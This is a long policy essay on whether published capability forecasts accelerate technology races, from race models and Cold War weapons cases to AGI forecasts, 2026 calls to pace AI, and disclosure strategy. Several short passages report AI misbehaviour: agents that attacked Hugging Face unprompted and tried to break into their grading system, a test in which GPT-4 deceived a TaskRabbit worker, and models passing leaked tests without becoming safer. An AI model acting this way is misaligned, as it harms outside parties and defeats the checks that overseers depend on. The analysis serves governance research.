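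This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that public knowledge of capabilities is often dangerous. The results differ because firms in the newer model can respond to a rival's racing by racing too, so each has a reason to hold back when others can see what it is doing. When firms can't respond, knowing that a rival is close only shows them that cutting corners might be worthwhile. A company's forecast about its unreleased models could therefore help rivals that are trying to pace one another, but make things worse between rivals that each have only one important decision left.

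### News about the date of a prize

Most capability forecasts give a rough date, but none of these race models includes a date directly. An earlier date makes the prize more valuable today. At a discount rate of 20% a year, a capability worth $1 billion in ten years is worth about $160 million now, while the same capability in three years is worth almost $580 million now. A company that would have to spend $300 million to compete would enter the race only in the second case.

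Adding teams to a race can affect the risk of disaster as much as giving them more information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with μ at 2, enmity at 1 and every team's capability public, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. If each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer when μ is high, because the winner is more likely to be very capable and careful.

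A confident date may also change how decisive people think the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states probably see a race as more decisive when they expect rapid progress or feel sure of the key technical facts, and give the early atomic bomb projects as an example. In their model, a more decisive race is riskier when each state knows only its own capability, unless there is no risk to begin with. For public capabilities, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than an extremely indecisive one. Perceived decisiveness is the most direct link between their model and capability forecasts, but it depends on a guess about how states form beliefs.

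A forecast can also weaken the incentive to race. Being first is worth less if companies expect everyone to have the capability within six months of the first company. If a lead brings in $2 billion a year, a company that expects to keep it for two years may spend far more to win than one that expects to lose it after six months. Forecasts that a capability will come soon and spread quickly may therefore attract many companies while giving each less reason to take large risks.

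### News about the danger

A warning can make rivals more willing to stop. In one example in *Racing to Ruin*, a firm's profits depend partly on how far it is ahead, and the danger grows as the technology advances. With the values the paper uses, perfectly observed firms stop after 3.5 units of time at the latest. If the danger is twice as great at every stage, the latest stopping point falls to 1.7. If profits depend twice as strongly on being ahead, it rises to 4.7. A forecast that stresses both the danger of a technology and the advantage of having it first could therefore have little net effect on when rivals stop.

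A warning about existing systems can even prolong a race. Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider a case in which the danger remains after both firms stop. The firms' choice then depends on how quickly further development adds to the danger, relative to the danger they already face. Suppose further development raises profits by 20% a year and adds 5 percentage points a year to the annual risk of disaster, and the firms discount the future at 10% a year. If the existing risk is 10% a year, they prefer to stop. If it is 40%, they prefer to continue, because they expect to lose most of their future profits anyway. In their September model, by contrast, a pause lets safety research catch up and reduce the danger, so greater danger makes pacing more likely.

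All these models assume that a disaster ruins the racers themselves. The assumption fits mirror life, since a mirror bacterium could infect the scientist who made it. It fits AI hacking poorly, because a laboratory usually survives when a criminal uses a tool like the laboratory's own to shut down a hospital. Forecasts of such attacks give laboratories a reason to slow down only if laws, customers or their own staff make them bear some of the harm. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier if they cared about society's losses as well as their own.

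## Have forecasts of rival weapons and advanced AI sped those programmes up?

Governments have several times hurried to build a technology because they believed a rival was close to having it. In the race models above, such news can also make a competitor give up or take more care. The most famous weapons forecasts began as secrets, so at first only a few officials and scientists could react to them.

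### The German atomic bomb

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for years. After chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, he asked other physicists not to publish measurements that would show whether a chain reaction was possible. A team in Paris published theirs anyway in April 1939. That same month, two scientists in Hamburg told the German army that the new research might lead to an explosive far more powerful than any in use.

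In August 1939 Szilard helped write a private letter, which Albert Einstein signed, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter had little effect at first, and the government's new uranium committee started with $6,000. A secret British report in 1941 had more effect. It judged that a bomb was feasible and that the material for one could be ready by the end of 1943. Roosevelt approved a serious effort that October, and at its peak the Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of America's national income.

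Fear of a German bomb helped to start the Allied bomb programme, but Germany gave up on building one during the war in 1942. Its physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, which seemed too long to affect the war, and the army needed the workers and materials elsewhere. American and British scientists learned of this only towards the end of 1944. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, then left the project because he had joined it to stop Hitler from having the only bomb. Almost all his colleagues stayed, and the programme continued.

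It is hard to judge how much that fear sped up the bomb. In peacetime, a government would have struggled to justify spending so much, so the bomb might have come several years later, perhaps even a decade later. But a country at war might have wanted the weapon described in the British report even if Germany had had no physicists.

Secrecy can also reveal a weapons programme to a rival. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched foreign journals for responses to a discovery he had made about uranium. He found none, and noticed that the leading American and British specialists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Bostrom described this risk of hiding an idea. But Flyorov's letter was probably not decisive. Soviet spies had already reported on the British research, and Stalin ordered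 an all-out effort only after America had destroyed Hiroshima.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union announced its first test of an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik in October. In November a committee gave President Eisenhower the secret Gaither report, which warned that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy America's bombers on the ground as early as 1959. Its main conclusions were in the newspapers by December, and John F. Kennedy and other politicians then campaigned on the predicted "missile gap".

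In secret estimates from 1958, the US air force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade, according to Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation. He said the Soviet Union had four in 1961, when America had about 40. A declassified estimate from September 1961 gives a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, still a small fraction of the forecast. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages".

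The missile-gap scare probably made America's missile programme larger and faster, though Eisenhower had already made the programme a top priority in 1955. Officials still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles after they knew that no gap existed, partly because the air force and its supporters in Congress wanted more.

Eisenhower had spy-plane photographs that cast doubt on the missile gap, but he kept the flights secret, so the false forecast survived in public. In October 1961 an American official announced that the United States was far ahead, which also exposed Khrushchev's bluff. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the next year, probably partly to make up for Soviet weakness.

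People remember these two forecasts because they overestimated a rival, but American intelligence also underestimated one. In mid-1949 it predicted that the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, and five months later President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. The test itself set off this new stage of the race, since the forecast had given Americans little reason to hurry.

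### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

Japan announced its Fifth Generation project at a conference in Tokyo in 1981. Its researchers planned to spend ten years building computers that could reason, understand speech and translate languages. In 1983 the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in their book *The Fifth Generation* that Japan could come to dominate computing.

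Other governments responded by funding programmes of their own. DARPA, the American military's research agency, spent about $1 billion over ten years on its new Strategic Computing programme. Britain started the £350 million Alvey programme, and the European Community also started a programme. American companies set up a joint research centre, and Congress relaxed competition law so that firms could do research together.

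Unlike Germany in 1942 or the Soviet Union in 1958, Japan was doing what its rivals feared. Its project, which had alarmed Congress, cost the equivalent of $300 million to $400 million. Strategic Computing alone cost two to three times as much. But Japan's special machines could not keep up with ordinary commercial computers, and the project had met few of its grander aims when its ten years ended in 1992. Strategic Computing also missed its main goals for intelligent machines, although it funded useful work on parallel computers and speech recognition.

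The public forecast therefore increased spending without bringing the predicted capability much closer, because nobody yet knew how to build it. Japan's announcement was only part of the reason for the spending. Robert Kahn, a senior DARPA official, already wanted a large computing programme, and the announcement gave him a good argument to use in Congress.

### Forecasts of general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most mental work at least as well as capable people. The best-known recent forecasts of it were public from the start. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a set of essays in which he forecast AGI by about 2027 and urged the United States to stay ahead of China. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) quotes his claim that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" and mentions reports that the essays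 influenced American policymakers.

Another former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario "AI 2027" with four co-authors in April 2025. It describes month by month how a race between America and China might end in catastrophe. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that it made frightening outcomes more likely by making them seem unavoidable and obscuring the points at which people could act.

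Kokotajlo and his colleagues had anticipated some of this. They wrote that they were trying to predict events accurately, not to recommend them. They also wrote a second ending, in which the Americans slow down, and offered prizes for the best competing scenarios. That is a good defence of their intentions, but it doesn't determine how readers will respond. A reader of the catastrophic ending might conclude that the two countries need a treaty, or just that America needs a bigger lead.

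Aschenbrenner's case is different because he wanted America to win the race. If his essays had an effect, it may have come as much from his advice as from the date he forecast.

A published trend can be more useful to a rival than either of these. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published "scaling laws", which showed that language models' errors fell predictably as the models, their training data and the computing power used to train them grew. A competitor could use the results to estimate how much better a larger model would be before paying to build it. However, OpenAI announced GPT-3 only four months later, and anyone who had missed the paper could see from that model that increasing size improved performance.

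### What founders, investors and officials did

The clearest evidence that warnings about AGI drew people into building it comes from the founders of the laboratories. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for two decades, had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

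Part of Altman's claim is easy to confirm, though he may have been teasing a critic. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an important early investor, through a 2010 conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. In 2015 Altman told Elon Musk in an email that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI later that year.

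These founders reacted to a general belief that AGI was possible, dangerous and coming, and no particular date seems to have mattered much to them. A forecast published in 2025 could not have the same effect, because they already ran AGI companies.

The evidence is weaker for investors. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund based on his forecast, and by mid-2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that expectations of AGI also lead to physical infrastructure, and gives the example of Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres that President Trump endorsed. The fund was worth about 0.3% of that, and buying shares from other investors gives a laboratory no new money. Stargate's backers expected AI to become much more powerful, but they had their own forecasts and didn't need Aschenbrenner's.

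Vice-President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read the forecast "AI 2027" and worried about the risks. Asked whether America could pause AI development if it had to, he said he didn't know because China might carry on, the same fear that makes rivals race.

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essays, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this as a sign that the idea of a race has taken hold in America. The timing is consistent with the essays having influenced the commission, but doesn't prove that they did.

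American officials were already worried about China when the essays appeared. The Biden administration had restricted exports of advanced chips to China 20 months before, in October 2022. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites journalists who found Biden's senior officials unusually blunt in private about their determination to keep China from winning. Aschenbrenner probably gave such officials a deadline and a vivid argument for what they already believed.

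The belief in a race has affected policy, whatever its source. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that American politicians use the race to argue against regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said America should beat China by innovating faster, not by burdening developers with European-style rules. *Against racing to AGI* adds that OpenAI has used the same argument against restrictions on training AI with copyrighted material. If such rules would have slowed laboratories down, a forecast can speed up AI this way without anyone spending more on it.

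China may not be racing to build advanced AI, despite American fears that it is. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls the contest between the two countries partly a fiction, and argues that the real race to AGI is among companies based mainly in the United States. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but warn that the United States could provoke it into doing so. That would resemble the missile gap, except that the Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961, whereas China already has strong AI companies that could speed up quickly if its government asked them to.

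### Revenue and working products

AI laboratories would have had strong reasons to hurry even if nobody had published a forecast. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without predicting that it would matter much. Within three weeks, managers at Google declared a "code red" and moved staff to competing products. No AGI forecast is known to have produced such a fast and visible reaction from a rival.

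The money at stake has grown a great deal since then. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A company with that much of other people's money has to show that its next model will be better than its competitors'. In *Anthropic CEO calls for slower AI model development amid rising risks* (Das, 2026), Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, doubted that companies would stop improving their models, because they face business pressure and fear that China would go ahead.

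Revenue and forecasts partly overlap as causes, since a company that borrows to build a data centre is relying on a forecast of what AI will be able to do in a few years. But laboratories base such forecasts on private test results and sales figures, so they learn little from public ones. Public forecasts probably have more influence on politicians, students and small investors, who don't have that data.

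Public forecasts have therefore probably sped up general AI mostly at the beginning, when the founding of the first companies depended on what a few people believed. Since ChatGPT, rivals' products and the prospect of profit seem to explain most of the speed. Forecasts now matter more for what governments allow.

### Is it worth forecasting when AGI will arrive?

If publishing forecasts of AGI speeds up its development even slightly, the benefits of the forecasts have to make up for that. Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that the benefits of further work on AGI "timelines" were smaller than many people in AI safety assumed.

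Part of his case was that the work had already succeeded. Surveys, books and quotations from leading researchers had shown that AGI this century was a serious possibility, and slightly better evidence was unlikely to persuade people who still disagreed. He also thought most of the useful actions are the same whether AGI is 10 or 30 years away. Laboratories need better risk assessment, governments need competent staff, and rivals need to talk to each other, all as soon as possible.

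Between 2020 and 2022, Brundage and his colleagues were confident that AI would get much better at producing text and images. They were right, but the forecast didn't help them prepare very much. They still had to examine each system once it existed and persuade people who had ignored the earlier predictions. Brundage admitted that his experience was weak evidence, since one person's failure to benefit from forecasts doesn't show that nobody can.

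One reply was that the value of very expensive projects does depend on when AGI is likely to arrive. If AGI is twice as likely to arrive in the next ten years, it can make sense to spend twice as much on a measure that helps only if AGI arrives in that time. A technology that takes 30 years to have an effect loses much of its value if AGI is likely in 20. Brundage accepted that decisions such as whether to fund a particular laboratory could be more sensitive to dates than the policy work he had in mind.

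The head of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, has gone further than Brundage. She complains that people drop good projects that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which often turn out worse. People who do this misread the forecasts, because a median date of 2028 still leaves a 50% chance that AGI comes later and the slower project has time to work.

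The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and skilled amateurs, has defended the field, writing that the institute's work had informed AI companies' rules for handling dangerous capabilities and had reached senior American security officials. Most of the details are confidential, but a public example is a grant programme for better AI tests. Its funder launched it partly because the institute's forecasters expected AI to master most existing tests within a few years.

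He also argued that people already choose careers and write policies based on dramatic claims about AI, so somebody should check whose claims are accurate. His institute's experts have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve, and he conceded that their accuracy had underwhelmed him. He agreed that evidence that a forecast influenced a decision doesn't show that the decision was good.

Neither of them measured whether published timelines speed AI up. Brundage mentioned that around 2017 many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, avoided talking publicly about early dates for fear of speeding AI up, and that the mood later changed. The institute's forecasts may even slow AI down, because most of its experts expect slower change than the heads of AI laboratories do, and an official who reads them may feel less need to race. If the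 experts are wrong again, though, that official will prepare too late.

### An experiment with a crisis scenario

A small experiment tested whether a story about conflict over AI changes what people expect. The researcher asked 42 members of an online chat group to estimate the chance of four kinds of cooperation between America and China in the next 100 years. About half first imagined being the American president in a story where a Chinese AI has begun to improve itself rapidly and China will soon give it control of the Chinese military. Advisers unanimously recommend an immediate strike, and the reader has to decide whether to order it.

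| Event in the next 100 years | Without the story | After the story |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to develop new biological or chemical weapons with AI | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI laboratories | 23% | 28% |
| Mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moves to a joint project | 13% | 20% |

People who had read the story thought every kind of cooperation was more likely, which is slight evidence against the fear that such scenarios make readers see conflict as inevitable. However, 38% of the readers ordered the strike.

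With only 42 people, a few unusual answers could have produced these differences. The combined result had a p-value of 0.040, so a difference at least that large would occur about 4% of the time if the story had no effect. But someone who is optimistic about inspections is probably optimistic about a pause too, so a test that treated the four answers as independent would make the result look stronger than it is. The strike figure is even less certain. If 8 of 21 readers ordered it, the true share among similar people could plausibly be from about 18% to 62%.

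The experiment's design also limits the conclusions. The participants all came from one group with an unusual interest in AI, and the story described a crisis with a forced choice, not a dated forecast. Nobody asked the other half about the strike, so the experiment can't show whether the story made people more aggressive. Estimating the chance of an agreement is also different from supporting or negotiating one.

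### The calls for restraint in 2026

In 2026 some people at leading AI companies began to call for slower progress. Employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Anthropic's chief executive made a similar call in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside each company, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first proposal.

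Das reported that Altman promised OpenAI would accept evaluators too, and that Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei did not want a slowdown to let China overtake America and its allies, and that he wanted to prevent this partly by restricting China's access to advanced chips.

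Trump rejected the idea within days. Rendall and colleagues quote him as declaring, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The Chinese reaction was also hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Beijing called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" and that the state-run Global Times saw it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei's support for chip restrictions made that suspicion understandable.

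Yet less than two weeks later, the two governments announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The dialogue is about AI in general, which the Trump administration calls "superintelligence". China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026). This suggests that China did not see the talks as a way to slow AI down.

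Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the aims that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave for the dialogue before a further summit in Shenzhen in November: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good methods for testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and warning each other directly of serious incidents. After the summit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. In Shenzhen, Trump said that he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, although he added that "we have to watch it".

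On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next main model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News reports that the company was moving engineers from improving models to safety work, and that smaller research projects were continuing. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much more intelligent than people an AI could become.

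Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumed for the sake of argument that AI would reach a critical level after six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would then add at most 12 weeks, and less in practice because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 12 to 18 months. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so the voluntary 14-day wait is far too short even by his own standard.

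Outsiders can't easily check the six-week delay either. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post on techtrenches.dev, notes that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and that the company had released new products in September and November as usual. The post still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share-sale prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

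Other evidence suggests that the race had not slowed much by then. In early November, a group said that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as a year earlier (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). Amodei conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a company which leads on safety by leading the industry "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), thinks this is a bad trade-off, because Anthropic draws its competitors into racing as well as copying its precautions.

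### Did forecasts or incidents prompt them?

Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind in September. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a trend he could observe inside his own company. The second was that in July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to, and had tried to break into the system that was grading them.

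The timing also suggests that forecasts alone were not enough. Campaigners had called for a pause in 2023, and "AI 2027" had appeared 17 months before Amodei's essay. In January 2026 he and Hassabis were willing to pause only if every competitor did. By September Amodei was making small commitments before anyone had agreed to match them. He said a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

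Alberto lists other events from about the same time, including an Anthropic researcher's widely read resignation and OpenAI's solution to a famous mathematical problem, and notes the suspicion that Amodei was advertising his company before its share sale. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests another commercial motive, since spending billions on ever larger models may not be the best way to sell AI. These explanations are compatible with sincere concern, and nobody outside the companies can say how much each one mattered.

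The November delay is harder to attribute to an incident, because Amodei said that no safety incident had caused it. He said Anthropic needed stronger safeguards before it trained a more capable model. The company was responding to what it expected its next model to be able to do, so a private forecast probably influenced this decision more than it influenced the September essay.

Forecasts also affected how people interpreted the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei acknowledged that it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He was alarmed by a prediction that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents might take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Someone who expected AI to stop improving could have read the same report and seen an embarrassing failure by one company.

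## How should a forecaster decide what to publish, to whom and when?

A forecaster has options between publishing everything and staying silent. For example, the institute that forecasts AI hacking could brief software makers before the public, or announce its conclusion but keep its test methods private. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to compare all the forms a disclosure could take, because each form changes what people learn, who learns it and when.

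### What to settle first

A forecaster should start by naming the outcome they hope to change. If only a few companies could create the capability, a forecast might persuade them or their governments to delay it. If many people will soon be able to create it, the forecaster can probably only reduce the harm, and should write mainly for defenders. AI may be moving towards this second case. Kembery (2024) points out in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that governments can track the huge data centres that train the largest models, but would find it much harder to control small models or ones that anyone can download.

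The forecaster can list the people who would act differently because of the forecast, and how long each would need to do so. A software maker might need weeks, while a hospital that must wait for its next budget might need a year. If nobody on the list could act in time, the forecast needs a different audience or may not be worth publishing.

Rivals belong on the list too, because some may speed up in response to a warning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI in which the winner takes nearly everything. In the model, even a real AI disaster barely slows the race unless it leads to something like liability rules, which change what the racers stand to gain or lose. If each company trusts itself more than its rival, a disaster could speed the race up.

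A forecast usually alarms people less than a disaster does, so a forecaster who wants rivals to slow down should also propose a way to make slowing down worthwhile for them. The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", followed that scenario with a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

To find out what attackers already know, the forecaster can ask security companies what criminals are discussing, or ask a competent outsider to try to reach the same conclusion from public sources. If the outsider manages it in a week, withholding the forecast won't protect anyone for long.

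The forecaster also has to check whether a defence exists and who must apply it. If one company can fix the problem for everyone, a private warning may be enough, but if thousands of owners must each act, the warning has to reach them all. Where there is no defence, as with mirror life, the forecast can be useful only for preventing the capability.

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers only security. Openness also helps science and lets the public monitor powerful institutions, so a forecast that slightly helps attackers can still be worth publishing.

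### Comparing the options

| Option | When it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Attackers already know the method, or outsiders need to check the claim | Attackers and rivals learn everything at once |
| Result without its method | General precautions work | Readers have to trust the forecaster, and others may rediscover the method |
| Conditional forecast | One decision would change the outcome | Nobody can test the forecast for the option people reject |
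| Private briefing | A few organisations can fix the problem | Someone may leak it, and everyone else stays unprepared |
| Staged release | Defenders can use a head start | Outsiders may catch up during the delay |
| Publication with tools or funds for defence | Many defenders lack skills or money | Preparing the help takes time and money |

A forecaster can combine these options. The UK AI Security Institute published its doubling times along with advice for defenders, and Anthropic paired a public forecast with early access to Mythos Preview.

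Governments are an obvious choice for a private briefing. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) asks AI developers to tell their home governments rapidly about potentially catastrophic risks from using AI to speed up AI research. A government can then order more tests or warn other developers without alerting criminals. But *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that an official body with enough power over laboratories could use safety reports to spy on their capabilities, or press the laboratories to help intelligence services.

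Briefing only one's own government also leaves out foreign rivals. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States and China use their AI dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify what each side is doing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that laboratories work together on safety, but even those in the same country may hesitate to brief one another, because competition law restricts what rivals can agree in private.

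Full publication can slow a race between rival laboratories. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that compete for the lead but share the risk of catastrophe. In an illustrative example, three laboratories race through the period of fastest progress in 18 months, while a common limit on research would stretch it to 69 months. In the model, if every laboratory published its capability findings at once, they would slow to the coordinated pace without a limit, because none could get ahead.

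Publishing findings calms a race between laboratories only if all of them publish. A laboratory that publishes alone gives its rivals its findings and gets none of theirs. The findings would also reach criminals, so the policy that best calms a race could be the worst one for preventing misuse.

### When a head start helps

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) argues that coordinated disclosure gives defenders a head start if attackers don't already know the flaw, the software's makers can patch it before attackers find it, and attackers then need a long time to turn the patch into an exploit. AI makes all three conditions less likely. The paper therefore asks when a laboratory should release a powerful model to defenders and when to everyone else.

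In its model, attackers have to find a flaw and build an exploit, while defenders have to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it. Attackers can also work backwards from the patch. In each round, each side attempts one step, and a better AI model raises the chance of success at most steps.

Suppose every step except shipping has a 20% chance of success per round. Attackers need 10 rounds on average to build an exploit, and defenders need 16 to ship a patch. If a new model doubles the chance to 40% for both, attackers need 5 rounds and defenders need 8.5. Defenders then ship the patch before the exploit is ready only about 15% of the time. If only defenders have the new model, they need 8.5 rounds while attackers still need 10, and defenders ship first about half the time.

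Landolt and colleagues find that giving defenders early access to a model beats both releasing it to everyone and withholding it from everyone. The laboratory's best delay also depends on how much it loses by waiting to sell the model. These results depend on the accuracy of the capability estimates, which the researchers got by asking a panel of language models. The researchers also assume that defenders can see exactly how far attackers have got, which makes defence look easier than it is.

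An institute that only publishes forecasts can brief defenders early but can't give them a better model, so they still have to search for flaws with the tools they have. Mosk's comparison of firms with and without Mythos suggests that an early briefing is worth considerably less than access to the model.

### The staged release of GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a small version because it feared that people would use the larger ones to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It released larger versions over the following months and the largest in November.

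Other researchers undermined the delay. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the largest model and published their version in August, partly to show that any malicious group could do the same. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, so that people could study the threat and develop ways to detect fake articles. The team published its code. It first gave the larger models only to researchers who asked by email, then released them to everyone several months later.

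Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When he later published his own team's model, he accepted that they were dangerous but argued that this called for more openness, because researchers needed the tools to prepare defences. Both arguments favour openness, but only the second depends on whether a defence exists.

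OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A single release can't show whether the delay prevented some misuse, the danger was smaller than OpenAI thought, or people misused the model without anyone noticing.

The case shows that a delay lasts only until someone else can do the same work, which took about six months here. OpenAI had also told the world that the result was possible and worth copying, and releasing the model slowly could not undo that. Google's researchers had a similar problem with the quantum circuits they kept secret. So before announcing a delay, a forecaster should estimate how soon outsiders could catch up and have a specific plan for what defenders will do in that time.

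### Hazards of reporting dangerous-capability tests

Many capability forecasts rely on tests of existing models. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) recommends such tests but warns that running and reporting them can cause harm.

A result can show that a new kind of attack is possible, which might encourage governments to invest in weapons or hacking programmes. Other materials help more directly. Attackers can train their own models on the test questions, or use the testers' prompts and training techniques to draw out the same ability in a similar model. Testers sometimes train a model to be dangerous to study it, and then have to prevent anyone from stealing it.

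Sharing results before a model's release can also worsen a race, because a competitor that learns what product is coming may hurry its own, leaving less time for safety work. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers promptly tell one another about unexpected alignment problems (cases where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). For dangerous capabilities, they suggest reporting only that a model has passed a high threshold, and waiting until its release to share more.

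Publishing only scores above a high threshold reveals less to rivals but gives defenders less warning. If OpenAI's hacking scores rose steadily from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November, reporting only scores above 75% would have warned defenders about a month and a half later than reporting scores above 50%. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* adds that if stricter rules apply only after a milestone, laboratories may race to reach it before the rules arrive or hide that they have reached it.

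Publishing a test can make it useless. If the questions end up in a model's training data, the model may learn to pass without becoming safer, much as Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests but polluted more on the road. Developers can guard against this by keeping some tests private. Running a test can also do harm. During one test of GPT-4, evaluators used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for small jobs.

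Different audiences need different amounts of detail. A regulator or auditor may need the full results and the company's reasons for thinking a release is safe, but a minister may learn more from a short demonstration. Neither audience needs the test questions to be published.

### Why rivals discount warnings

A laboratory gains if its warning persuades a competitor to slow down, so the competitor has a reason to doubt the warning. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* studies two laboratories that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each laboratory decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

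In what the paper calls a "hysteresis trap", each laboratory is so afraid of losing its position that it sets too high a threshold of risk for acting, and even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expressed a similar fear in September 2026 when he said America couldn't pause AI because China wouldn't. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters", and no safety warning can persuade someone who really believes that.

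Suspicion weakens a warning, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 20% chance that a new training method is dangerous. Its rival runs a test that raises an alarm 90% of the time if the method is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is safe. If the laboratory is sure that the rival reports the result honestly, a warning should raise its estimate of the danger to 69%. But if it thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival would warn whatever the test showed, the warning should raise its estimate to only 30%.

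If the laboratory runs an equally good test of its own and that test also raises an alarm, its estimate rises to about 80%. The paper similarly concludes that a warning is most credible when rivals are close to verifying the evidence for themselves. But rivals may need the test materials that Shevlane and colleagues want developers to protect.

A laboratory can also mislead by publishing selectively, without faking anything. Suppose it runs ten independent tests on a harmless model, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm. There is a 65% chance that at least one test will raise an alarm, and the laboratory could publish only that result. According to the paper, selectively revealing evidence to make a danger look worse can undermine trust in shared evidence, so even an honest warning may later fail.

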